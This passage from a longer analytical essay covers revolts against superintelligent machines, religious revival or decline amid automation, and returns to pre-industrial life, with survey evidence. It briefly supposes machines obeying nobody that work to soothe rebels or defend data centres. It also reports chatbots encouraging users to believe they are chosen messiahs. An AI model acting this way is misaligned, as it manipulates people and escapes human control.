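The Swing rioters could do without threshing machines because they still owned flails and knew how to use them. People who had relied on superintelligence for medicine would have nothing to fall back on once the last human doctors had retired. If machines had cut the yearly risk of death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a return to the old risk would mean 900,000 more deaths a year in a country of 100 million people. Few rebels could keep public support for long if that many more people were dying.

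Rebels with a more modest aim might keep the machines that grow food and treat the sick but forbid them to do further research. This would hurt nobody immediately, so it could attract people who would never vote to close the hospitals. Such a backlash would target science but leave most existing technology alone, the reverse of Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants while continuing scientific research.

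Whether either revolt could succeed would depend on whom the machines obeyed. If they obeyed the voters, a majority could order them to stop without a riot. If they obeyed a few owners, the rebels would face machines that, unlike the soldiers of 1830, would not refuse to fire. The rebels could not threaten to strike either. They might still cut power lines or attack data centres, but a superintelligence guarding these sites would probably anticipate the attack.

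If the machines obeyed nobody, the rebels would need their consent to stop research. A machine that cared about human wishes might agree to stop research that most people hated. It could also try to remove the causes of the revolt by paying people more, proving that a feared experiment was safe, or helping clergy reconcile their doctrines with new discoveries. Resentment would be the hardest cause to remove, because people who were tired of a machine that always knew best would also resent its attempts to calm them.

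## A turn toward religion

People who resent a machine whose judgment is always better than their own may look for another authority, and religion is an obvious candidate. Writers who predict a religious turn after a singularity mean different things by it. Established faiths might regain followers, new faiths might form around the machines, or people might search for spiritual meaning without joining any group.

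Surveys usually measure religion by what people believe, how often they pray or attend services, and which religion they identify with. These measures can differ widely. Mbah reports in *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* that 70% of American adults identify with a religion, 47% pray every day and 34% attend services at least once a month. A revival of traditional religions should raise all of these measures, while a private search for meaning could raise belief without raising attendance.

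People also overstate how often they attend religious services. The economist Devin Pope used mobile-phone locations to estimate that about 5% of Americans attend weekly, while roughly 22% tell surveys that they do. A rise in reported attendance may therefore mean only that more people want to be seen as churchgoers.

### Arguments for a revival

In *The Decline of the West*, Oswald Spengler argued that every civilisation passes through an age of reason, after which its people tire of reason and return to the faith of their ancestors, adding little to it. He called this return a "second religiousness". His main example was the Roman Empire, where educated people who had once argued about philosophy took up the cults of Isis and Mithras. He thought the West was still many generations from this stage.

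The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin explained in *Social and Cultural Dynamics* (1937–41) how a materialistic culture could give way to a religious one. People in a "sensate" culture trust only their senses and value material things, while those in an "ideational" culture trust revelation and value the spirit. Sorokin argued that each outlook captures part of the truth but neglects more of it the longer it dominates, until its failures drive people to the other. His assistants classified thousands of works of European art and found that the religious share fell from 97% in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries to about 4% in the early twentieth. He concluded that sensate culture was near its limit.

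The art shows a huge change, but only in one direction. Sorokin had to rely on Greece, Rome and medieval Europe to call it half of a cycle, and they provide about two swings. Spengler had only a handful of civilisations, and he drew their boundaries himself. Sorokin also expected the return to faith to come through a terrible crisis, so his theory gives little reason to expect a revival in a society that reaches abundance peacefully.

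A more practical argument is that people might turn to congregations if machines take their jobs, because congregations provide much of what jobs offer besides pay. Something like this already happens in Israel, where nearly half of ultra-Orthodox men of working age have no paid job and many study religious texts instead. Their communities honour this study, and state support helps to pay for it.

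But those men were devout before they gave up paid work. For everyone else, religion competes with other uses of free time. Many American states once made shops close on Sundays. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found in *The Church versus the Mall* (2008) that church attendance and donations fell after states repealed these laws. In other work, they found that churches cut their charitable spending by about 30% in the 1930s as the government's New Deal took over relief for the poor. An automated economy would provide far better entertainment than a shopping mall, and perhaps far more generous relief than the New Deal.

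Robin Hanson expects a religious revival among copied minds, not ordinary humans. He argues that farming societies needed strong religions to make people conform, work hard and obey, which did not come naturally to the descendants of foragers. Wealth has since eased the pressure to live this way, so people in rich countries have drifted back towards the freer habits of foragers. Among copied minds living at subsistence, poverty and competition would bring back farmers' values, including religion.

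This part of Hanson's scenario fits the evidence that poorer societies are more religious, but it has a weakness. He expects most copies to descend from about a thousand people, chosen for being exceptionally good workers. If 900 of them were atheists, billions of copies would begin as atheists, and a revival would depend on poverty making them religious. The copies would also fear death less than we do, since a person could survive the loss of one copy.

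### Security and secularisation

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart predict nearly the opposite for a rich society. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), they argue that religion weakens as people gain existential security, the sense that they can take survival for granted. Applied to life after a singularity, the argument runs:

1. People whose survival is uncertain need reassurance and predictable rules.
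2. Religion provides both, so insecure people value it more.
3. People who grow up secure feel less need for it.
4. As secure generations replace insecure ones, the whole society becomes less religious.
5. Abundance would make nearly everyone secure.

Norris and Inglehart tested the first four steps with surveys from nearly 80 societies. In mainly agricultural societies, 44% of people attended services weekly and 64% said religion was very important in their lives. In post-industrial societies, both figures were about 20%. The comparison cannot separate the effect of security from that of everything else that comes with wealth, such as schooling, city life and television, but the gap is large and appears across several religions.

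Changes over time have been less regular. Inglehart later reported that between 1981 and 2007 people became more religious in 33 of the 49 countries he could track, many of which were growing richer. Some of the 33 were former communist countries, where religion returned after governments stopped suppressing it and the economy collapsed. From about 2007 to 2019, 43 of the 49 became less religious. Security might explain both periods if its effects take a generation to appear, but a theory that allows such long lags is hard to refute.

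The United States is the best-known exception, since it is richer than most of Europe and much more religious. Norris and Inglehart answer that many Americans are not very secure, because a serious illness or a lost job can ruin them. Insecurity is a harder explanation to apply to the Gulf states, whose citizens have free health care and well-paid public jobs but remain devout. The Czech Republic is poorer than the United States but is among the least religious countries in the world, partly because of its history under Catholic emperors and communist governments.

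Frederick Solt and colleagues found that both rich and poor people are more religious in more unequal countries, even though the rich have little to fear. They suggest that wealthy people promote religion because it helps to justify their position. If so, people might stay religious in an automated economy where nobody went hungry but the owners grew far richer than everyone else.

The sociologist Rodney Stark rejected the theory altogether. He argued that demand for religion is roughly constant and that attendance depends on supply. Europe's state churches grew lazy because they had a monopoly, while American churches had to compete. On this view, abundance might help religion, since an AI could tailor a faith to every taste. But in 2002 David Voas and two colleagues showed that the statistics behind Stark's claim were unreliable, because the usual measure of competition can correlate with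 church membership, positively or negatively, even where competition has no effect.

### Robots, artificial intelligence and belief

Automation might weaken religion even if it didn't make people richer. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people have always used religion partly as a tool, such as to ask for rain or a cure. Earlier technology took over some of these tasks without ending belief. AI could weaken belief more because many people see its powers as almost supernatural. The table shows how the researchers tested this idea.

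| People studied | Measure of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 million people in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Industrial robots in use | The share calling religion important fell about 3% a decade in countries with many robots and barely changed in those with few |
| Over 1 million people in 110 American metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% a decade where growth was fast and did not change significantly where it was slow |
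| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's job | The odds of believing in God were 45% lower in jobs one standard deviation above the average |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian food company, over three weeks | How often they used AI | Those who used it more reported less religious thought and activity a week later |
| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about AI or about other science | Those who read about AI agreed less that it strengthened their faith, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale |

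The first two results hold after controlling for income, and the first also holds after controlling for electricity and mobile phones. The income control matters because robots are most common in rich countries, which are less religious anyway. Still, robots in a car factory are a poor measure of how much automation most people in a country encounter. The effect is also slow. At 3% a decade, a country where 70% of people call religion important would take more than 60 years to fall to 50%.

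Many of the programmers in New Zealand probably had little faith before they learned to program, so the dramatic result there may overstate the link. To allow for this, Jackson and colleagues followed 5,542 people through at least six rounds of the survey. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link between programming and belief. The ratio was 0.93 when they compared different people and 0.98 when they compared the same person at different times. A job with more programming therefore seems to go with a small loss of belief, though most programmers did not work with AI until recently.

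The choice of comparison group limits what this experiment can show about cause. One group read about subjects such as ChatGPT and the other about subjects such as photosynthesis. Both then rated how far they agreed that the reading strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Believers may well see God's work in photosynthesis but not in a chatbot, so the lower score for AI could mean that reading about AI weakened people's faith, or only that it didn't strengthen it. A third group that read nothing religious or scientific, and rated its faith in the same way before and after, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

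Jackson and colleagues accept that people also turn to religion for moral guidance and purpose, which machines may be slower to replace. Many people dislike the idea of a machine making moral decisions, and they may object to machine preachers for the same reason. *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) studied a Buddhist temple in Kyoto and a Taoist one in Singapore where robots gave sermons, as well as American Christians who read a sermon supposedly written by an AI. People found the machines less credible than human preachers and were less religiously committed afterwards. Preachers seem to need a personal stake in their faith to be credible, and a robot makes no sacrifices for a religion.

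### Earthquakes, war and the pandemic

If security weakens religion, danger should strengthen it. Disasters test this better than comparisons between rich and poor countries do, because where they strike does not depend on what people believe. In February 2011 an earthquake killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand. The psychologists Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia surveyed the same group of New Zealanders before and after it. Religious affiliation rose among those the earthquake affected and fell in the rest of the country.

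The economist Jeanet Bentzen found the same pattern worldwide in *Acts of God?* (2019), which matched surveys of religious belief to records of natural disasters in each district. People became more religious when an earthquake had recently struck nearby. The effect faded with time, but not completely. Children of immigrants were more religious if their parents came from a country with many earthquakes, even when the children had grown up somewhere safe. War seems to have similar effects. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan who had suffered more from civil war were more likely to join religious groups and take part in rituals years later.

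Bentzen also studied the pandemic using Google searches in 95 countries. In March 2020 the share of searches about prayer rose to the highest level ever recorded, and it stayed about 10% above normal for the rest of the year. Searches rose in both rich and poor countries, but they rose more where people were already religious. This suggests that fear revives existing faith more easily than it creates new faith.

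The surge did not bring people back to church. In Britain, weekly attendance fell during the pandemic and has not recovered, and in the United States about the same share of people pray daily as in 2020. People in a frightened society might therefore pray more but attend services less, particularly if the danger also keeps them at home.

This evidence suggests that religion should continue to decline in most rich countries if machines bring secure incomes and better medicine without much disruption. If machines bring mass unemployment, war or a visible risk of extinction, religion should grow, at least for a while. The effect depends on how safe people feel, so even generous payments might not weaken religion much if people expected the government to cancel them.

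Very long lives could make a temporary revival last. In Norris and Inglehart's theory, societies become secular mainly because generations that grew up insecure die and are replaced by generations that grew up secure. If a frightening transition made people devout and medicine then kept them alive for centuries, their children would grow up secure but be a small minority. If the transition was calm and a later century was dangerous, the same lag would keep society secular.

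### The revivals reported in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on YouGov polling. The report showed monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales rising from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Critics pointed out that other surveys had found no such rise, but the society stood by the report for almost a year (Religion News Service, 2026).

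The Bible Society withdrew its "Quiet Revival" report in March 2026, after YouGov admitted an error. According to Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, YouGov had not switched on the checks that should have removed duplicate answers, people outside the UK, and people who clicked through without reading. YouGov recruits its respondents online and pays them small rewards, so careless or dishonest answers are a constant risk. These answers distort estimates most when the group being measured is small. If only 4% of young people actually go to church, a few hundred false answers can make it appear that many more do.

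*No revival in sight* gives better figures because they come from NatCen's British Social Attitudes survey, which picks addresses at random instead of relying on volunteers. The table shows the share of adults who said they attended a Christian service at least once a week.

| Age | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 5% | 4% |
| 35–54 | 9% | 5% |
| 55–69 | 8% | 5% |
| 70 and over | 18% | 9% |

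These figures may also explain why some clergy believe that the young are coming back. In a town with 1,000 adults in each age group, churches would have had 400 weekly worshippers in 2017, 50 of them under 35. In 2025 they would have had 230, 40 of them under 35. The young would have gone from one worshipper in eight to more than one in six, even though their number fell.

The Bible Society still maintains that the report's main themes are true, arguing partly that young people who call themselves Christian are more likely to practise than older Christians. NatCen also finds this difference, but it is only about six percentage points and was just as large before the pandemic. 25% of people under 35 identify as Christian, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. YouGov plans to repeat its survey with better checks.

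The American evidence is sounder but more puzzling. In *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, Cooperman (2026) draws on Pew Research Center surveys that also sample addresses at random. Religion in the United States has been stable since about 2020, after decades of decline. Cooperman finds no clear evidence that any generation that can be tracked over time has recently become more religious. But the youngest adults, who turned 18 too recently to be tracked, stand out.

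| Born | Attend monthly | Pray daily | Call religion very important | Identify with a religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 41% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| 2000–2003 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 50% |
| All adults | 34% | 47% | 44% | 70% |

Young adults born from 2000 to 2003 are the least religious group in the country by most of these measures (Diamant 2026, *Mixed signals on religion for young adults in U.S*). Those a few years younger attend services more often than the average adult but pray less and are less likely to identify with a religion. This does not look much like a wave of conversions. Many people aged 18 to 22 live with their parents or return to them in the holidays, so some may attend simply because their family does, and may stop when they leave home.

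For some young men, church may also have become part of a political identity. Mbah reports that 47% of the youngest men attend monthly, compared with 35% of the youngest women, a reversal Pew had never seen before. Attendance is also higher among young Republicans (55%) than young Democrats (31%). But young women and young Democrats also attend more than several older groups, so politics cannot be the whole explanation.

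The share of Americans who thought religion was gaining influence rose from 18% in 2024 to 37% in 2026 (Zeale News, 2026), but attendance at religious services hardly changed over roughly the same period.

We also can't learn much yet about AI's effect on religion from these figures. AI spread through American life between 2020 and 2026, and monthly attendance went from 33% to 34%. If automation reduces religion by 3% a decade, as Jackson and colleagues found, the effect over six years would be under two percentage points, which a survey could easily miss. A survey might also miss a modest rise caused by fear of AI.

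### Meaning without membership

About 29% of American adults have no religious affiliation, but only 5% are atheists and 6% agnostics, according to a large 2025 Pew study reported in America Magazine (2025). The largest unaffiliated group, 19% of adults, chose "nothing in particular". Many of them believe in something, and 86% of all adults in the study said that people have a soul or spirit as well as a body.

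Christianity Today (2025) described a minister in Portland, Oregon, who met young people who believed in astrology, crystals, aliens and pagan gods, often all at once, and who tried a little of each. An AI that knew a person's tastes could serve this kind of search very well. It could write a meditation for someone's bad week or a funeral rite for their cat, and unlike a congregation, it would never ask them to help with shared work.

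The convenience of a private spirituality is also a weakness, because the benefits of volunteering, and probably many of the benefits of churchgoing, come from regularly seeing people who notice when you are missing. A private spirituality offers comfort but little company or status, so it would replace less of what people lose with their jobs. It is also harder to pass on to children than a religion with weekly services, so it may not outlast the person who holds it.

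### What churches have said about AI

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter on Catholic teaching. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the Industrial Revolution. That encyclical defended both private property and workers' right to form unions.

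Pope Leo's first encyclical urges the world to "disarm" AI, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch in the Vatican, and the Church has held talks with technology companies for nearly a decade. The Vatican had already warned in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) that people might make an idol of AI, which could prove more seductive than older idols because it seems to answer back. A 2019 statement of principles by American evangelicals welcomed useful AI but denied that a machine can bear moral responsibility or have the worth of a person.

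None of these churches rejects the technology outright, but they object to treating machines as people or people as machines. This message could appeal to those whom the economy no longer needs, because a church, unlike an employer, can tell them that nobody is replaceable. It might not increase churchgoing, however. *Rerum Novarum* inspired Catholic unions and political parties, yet churchgoing still declined in most of industrial Europe.

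Some believers may refuse to use AI for reasons of conscience. In October 2026, Diamant's newsletter listed a Religion News Service story about a Kentucky man who was the first humanist to obtain a religious exemption from using AI. If such exemptions spread, refusing AI could become a mark of membership, as refusing alcohol or pork is in some faiths.

### Faiths built around machines

The best-documented attempt to found a religion of AI failed. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, set up a church called Way of the Future, whose papers described the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. It attracted far more interest from journalists than from worshippers. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to a civil-rights charity. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

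Less organised reverence may be more common. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* interviewed people whose partners or relatives believed that a chatbot had revealed cosmic secrets to them or chosen them as a messiah. These beliefs can spread without a founder or a building because a chatbot can encourage each user separately. For such private revelations to become a religion, people would have to agree on what the chatbot revealed, which is difficult if it tells every user that he is the chosen one.

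Older religions may instead make room for machines. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes how Japanese factories once welcomed new robots with ceremonies by Shinto priests. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, trees and things people make, so believers can accept robots without a new theology. When a golden automaton appeared at the celebrations for Emperor Hirohito in 1928, some visitors prayed to it. Those prayers did not lead to a church that worships robots, and the later experiments with robot preachers suggest that even Japanese worshippers do not give a machine a priest's authority.

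A superintelligence would be much more impressive than a golden automaton. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which people linked robots and AI with gods more than with humans. Yet people seldom worship things that work reliably. They don't pray to hospitals, for example, though hospitals cure diseases that once drove families to prayer. A machine would be more likely to inspire worship if its decisions were powerful and hard to predict, as the weather was for farmers. A superintelligence that hid its reasons, or granted some requests and refused others without explanation, would therefore be more likely to be worshipped than one that paid everyone an income.

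### Whether belief in the singularity is a religion

Geraci finds a religious pattern in forecasts of the singularity. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers believed that God would soon defeat evil and create a new world, where the faithful would live for ever in perfect bodies. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec predict that technology will soon overcome the limits of the body and that people will live for ever as software, perhaps alongside reconstructions of the dead. Most such forecasters reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that we need a new religion.

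The resemblance is real, and Geraci argues that it helps explain why these ideas spread so easily in the West and influence how people fund and discuss robotics. He says this influence matters whether or not the forecasts are plausible, so his comparison doesn't show whether they are true. Alchemists had mystical reasons for hoping to turn one metal into another, yet physicists later did it in a reactor.

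The grounds for a forecast are a better guide to its reliability than its resemblance to religious prophecy. In 1970 the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey argued from scripture that the last days could come within about 40 years of Israel's foundation in 1948, and he was wrong. Kurzweil's case for very long lives depends on medical progress, so falling death rates could support it and stagnant ones could count against it. The religious parallel is still a reason to look out for wishful thinking, especially about dates. Kurzweil, for example, is 78 and expects longevity escape velocity soon enough to benefit from it.

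## A return to pre-industrial life

Some religious communities have limited their use of modern technology for generations, so writers who predict a return to older ways of living often use them as models. These writers tend to confuse three outcomes. Reversion is the deliberate return of a whole society to the technology of an earlier age. An enclave is a community that limits its own technology while the society around it does not. A forced loss occurs when the survivors of a collapse can no longer make what they used to make.

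It can be hard to tell from appearances which of these has happened. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) sets out ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years to help astronomers look for distant civilisations. Two end in a stable state after a collapse, and one swings between growth and collapse. In three of the ten, the light from Earth's atmosphere would look just as it did before farming began, although the planet would be full of technology. People in such a world might live in villages and plough with horses while machines they never saw kept them safe and fed, which would make it an enclave even if every human being lived there.

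### What reversion would demand

Conn's one-sentence summary of Max Tegmark's reversion scenario doesn't explain how eight billion people would come to live like the Amish. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), humanity long ago destroyed its thinking machines in a war called the Butlerian Jihad, and its scripture forbids making "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". This is far from a return to pre-industrial life, because Herbert's characters still travel between the stars and train people to do the work of computers.

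The first problem in a real return to pre-industrial life would be food. In 1800, when almost everyone lived without industry, the world had about one billion people. It now has more than eight billion, and roughly half of them depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. Farmers without tractors would also need land to feed draught animals. In the 1910s, American farmers used about a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules.

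The world could avoid hunger if its population shrank first. If it shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 210 years to fall from 8.3 billion to one billion. A society that began reverting now would therefore have to keep to its plan for seven or eight generations, most of which would still need industry.

Medicine might be harder to give up than machinery. Before modern medicine and sanitation, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. If that happened again, women would need to have about four children each to keep the population steady, and most parents would lose at least one. People would still know to boil water and wash their hands, which would prevent some of these deaths, but they could not make antibiotics or vaccines in quantity without a chemical industry.

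The remaining problem is defection. The more completely other communities give up modern machines, the more one community gains by keeping a few lorries and machine guns. Someone would have to watch for cheating everywhere, which police on horseback could not do. The police would need better technology than everyone else, and engineers to maintain it. A superintelligence could do the job without human police, but the society would then depend on the most advanced machine ever built.

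### Guns in Japan and tools in Tasmania

Japan is the usual example of a country that deliberately returned to an older technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan's rulers then went back to the sword. The Tokugawa government brought gunmaking under central control from 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japanese firearms had hardly improved in two centuries.

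Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. Conrad Totman argued that demand for guns fell because the wars had ended, and David Howell has shown that farmers kept large numbers of them to drive off boar and deer. The samurai also kept guns in their armouries. These objections reduce Perrin's case to the claim that a strong government with no foreign enemy nearby could let one weapon stagnate for about 250 years. Other Japanese crafts kept improving during that time, and the government started buying modern guns soon after the Americans came.

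Tasmanians seem to have lost technology without planning to. People reached the island on foot, and rising seas cut it off from Australia around the start of the present warm period. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) lists bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs among the things Tasmanians probably lost over the next 8,000 years or so. Henrich attributes the losses to a population too small to keep difficult skills alive. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) gives the eighteenth-century population as about 4,000.

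In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the best toolmaker in a group of *N* people. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*. Learners vary, with a spread of *β*, so now and then one of them does better than the master. The average level of skill changes in each round of copying by

*β*(ln *N* + 0.58) − *α*.

Skill therefore improves only if *N* is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.58). If *α*/*β* is 5 for an easy tool and 9 for a hard one, the easy tool needs a group of about 83 people and the hard one about 4,500. An island of 4,000 people would then keep the easy tool and slowly lose the hard one.

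Critics doubt that this is why Tasmanians had simple tools. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson (2019) argue that data on hunter-gatherers' tools contradict the model and instead fit the explanation that people make complicated tools where a failed hunt would be especially dangerous. On this view, Tasmanians may have stopped making some things because they could live well enough without them. Read and Andersson also think complex cultures may produce dense populations, rather than the reverse.

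They do accept that some technologies need a large population to support them, and modern industry is plainly one of them. A few thousand survivors of a collapse might keep a forge going, but they could not run a chip factory even with every manual in front of them. A society that gave up industry by choice would face the same problem, and after a few generations nobody would have the skills to rebuild industry quickly.

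### Going back to the land

In the 1970s many young people in rich countries moved to the countryside to grow their own food. The sociologist Jeffrey Jacob estimated in *New Pioneers* (1997) that more than a million people in North America were doing so by the end of the decade. Few lived off the land alone. In Jacob's survey of smallholders, the largest group had full-time jobs elsewhere and farmed in the evenings and at weekends. Many others went home after some cold winters, an unaffordable medical bill or a divorce.

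Communes leave better records. The table compares religious and secular communes in four samples. The first, third and fourth come from *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006), which reviews earlier research and adds its own. The second comes from the anthropologist Richard Sosis.

| Communes | Measure | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 in the United States, 1776–1900 | Lasted 10 years | 63% | 17% |
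| 200 in the United States, mostly nineteenth-century | Lasted 20 years | 39% | 6% |
| 17 in California | Average life | 20 years | 10 years |
| 454 in North America, active in 1995 | Still active in 2000 | 86% | 78% |

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined what 83 nineteenth-century communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer. Stricter secular communes did not last longer. People seem much more willing to put up with hardship when they think it serves God than when they were promised a better life on Earth and can see that they haven't got one.

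The modern sample casts some doubt on the importance of religion. Bader and colleagues found that religion no longer had a statistically significant effect on a commune's survival once they controlled for its size, its age and whether it owned its land. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5, and doubling the membership raised them by about 39%. The analysis still estimated that religious communes had about 48% better odds than similar secular ones, but its sample of 233 communes was too small to confirm even this large difference. The religious communes were also older on average, and if religion helped them reach that age, controlling for age hides part of its effect.

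Many of these groups did not object to technology. The directory used for the modern sample accepted anything from vegetarians sharing a city loft to Christians living off the land. The figures are therefore evidence about how long people will live together for an ideal, and a community that also gave up electricity would probably find it harder. One Colorado commune that meant to live simply, in touch with nature, closed in 1999 after 11 years. Its former members blamed poor leadership, having no way to settle arguments, and "too much transient energy".

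### A bet on collapse

Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in public, thought industry would end without people having to be persuaded to give it up. In 1995 he told Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that industrial civilisation would collapse within 25 years. Kelly bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to the disaster he described.

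Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, reproduces the decision that William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, gave on the last day of 2020. Sale had predicted three things:

| Prediction | Patrick's verdict |
|---|---|
| Economic collapse, with the dollar and yen worthless | Kelly won easily, with share prices at a record |
| War between rich and poor, within and among nations | A toss-up, slightly in Sale's favour |
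| Environmental disaster on a large scale | Sale won, because of fires, floods and melting ice |

The bet required all three to happen together, so Patrick awarded it to Kelly but called it "a squeaker". Sale refused to accept that he had lost, and Kelly called him a cad, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Rad Geek People's Daily's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Sale did not take up Kelly's offer of double or nothing on 2045.

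Patrick was generous to Sale, scoring his predictions by their general direction although they had been more specific. Sale had said, for example, that the hole in the ozone layer could make Australia unlivable. About 25 million people were living there in 2020, and the ozone layer was recovering because governments had banned the chemicals that damaged it. This fits Kelly's own explanation that Sale judged the problems well but underestimated people's ability to solve them. One lost bet can't show that industrial society is safe, and 25 years is a short time in the life of a civilisation, but the bet does show how easily people can mistake a list of real problems for an imminent collapse.

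### How the Amish choose technology

The Amish vet modern technology more than they reject it, asking what a device would do to the community. Each congregation of 20 to 40 households has its own rules, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. A car would let people work, shop and make friends far away, so the Amish may not own one, though most may pay a neighbour for a lift. In Overcoming Bias' *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Robin Hanson adds that groups like the Amish also avoid technologies whose upkeep requires training among outsiders.

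Amish congregations differ in the technology they allow. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, report that the strictest groups own no telephones and use one only in an emergency, while the most lenient allow mobile phones that can call and text. Very few households openly keep a computer, but some businesses use "Amish computers" with filtered internet access.

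Amish life depends on the industrial economy, although buggies and lanterns tend to obscure this. Factories make the steel for Amish tools, most Amish businesses' customers are outsiders, and only a minority of the Amish now farm. Holmes County, Ohio, has one of the two largest Amish settlements. Young adults from poorer homes there earned 24% more in 2019 than their counterparts had in 2005, the biggest relative rise in any American county, according to Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024). The country around them also provides roads, courts and an army, although the Amish are pacifists.

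Their health shows this dependence best. Cory Anderson of Penn State used records on about 90% of the Amish population to estimate their life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. People who really lived as in 1750 would probably average no more than half that. The Amish have given up many conveniences, but they have kept modern medicine, the part of industrial life that would be most painful to lose. They go to hospital when they are seriously ill, and their churches help pay the bill.

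### Outbreeding everyone else

Hardly anyone joins the Amish. Anderson found only 154 converts in the past 70 or 80 years, whereas about a million people tried country life in the 1970s. The Amish population has still grown greatly, because Amish families are large and most of their children stay. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups could take over whole societies in this way. Hanson expects "Amish-like" groups to end the worldwide fall in birth rates by replacing everyone else.

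If a group grows while the people around it do not, it must eventually become the majority. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) reports that there are 421,200 Amish in North America and that their number doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, they would pass one billion in about 225 years.

The starting growth rate is less certain than it seems. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complains that people often quote a doubling time without giving a source. Elizabethtown College's figures imply a doubling time of 22 years based on growth since 2017, but 28 years based on the past year alone. At the slower rate, the Amish would not reach a billion for about 316 years. But a single year's count is a rough estimate, so it is too early to conclude that growth has slowed.

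If women have *b* children each and a share *s* of those children stay, each generation is about *bs*/2 times as large as the last. Anderson's estimates of 6.1 children and 85% staying make it 2.6 times as large. The table shows how growth changes if births per woman or the share who stay falls, with 28 years between generations.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Doubling time | 400,000 people reach one billion in |
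|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 85% | 20 years | 230 years |
| 6.1 | 60% | 32 years | 360 years |
| 4 | 85% | 37 years | 410 years |
| 3 | 70% | 400 years | 4,500 years |

Birth rates have already fallen in the groups that Kaufmann and Hanson rely on. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) reports that in one Ohio settlement, Amish women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children each, and later generations had fewer. The decline was similar in size and timing to that among other Americans, according to Marginal Revolution's *Toward a Jungian theory of Amish fertility?* (2018). That is surprising in a community that avoids television and most forms of birth control, and it suggests that even the Amish are less isolated than the argument requires.

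Other groups have done much worse. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* checked Kaufmann's examples about a decade later and found that most had fewer children and were keeping fewer of them in the faith. Kaufmann had cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30% a decade. Their church reported growth of under 20% between 2010 and 2020, and the number of new children on its rolls fell by almost half. The two clear exceptions were the Amish and similar groups, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel.

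Two Israeli institutes count the Haredim differently. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, give a population of 1.45 million that grows by 4.2% a year and will reach two million in 2033. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, find 1.31 million and growth of 3.45%, after subtracting the 13.5% of young people who leave. On their figures, Haredim will make up 22% or 23% of Israelis by 2065, compared with 32% in the official forecast. If births fall from 6.2 per woman to five, the share will be 18%. Fairly small differences in assumptions can therefore change a 40-year forecast from 32% to 18%, so a 226-year forecast deserves much less trust.

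*I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, argues that such groups keep their birth rates up by keeping women at home and poorly educated. This doesn't fit the Haredim very well. Cahaner and Malach report that 81% of Haredi women have jobs, about the same as other Jewish women in Israel, and that 77% of girls take at least one school-leaving exam, up from 31% in 2008–09. Haredi women still have more than six children each. But births per woman fell by about one while women's education and employment rose, so the blog may be partly right.

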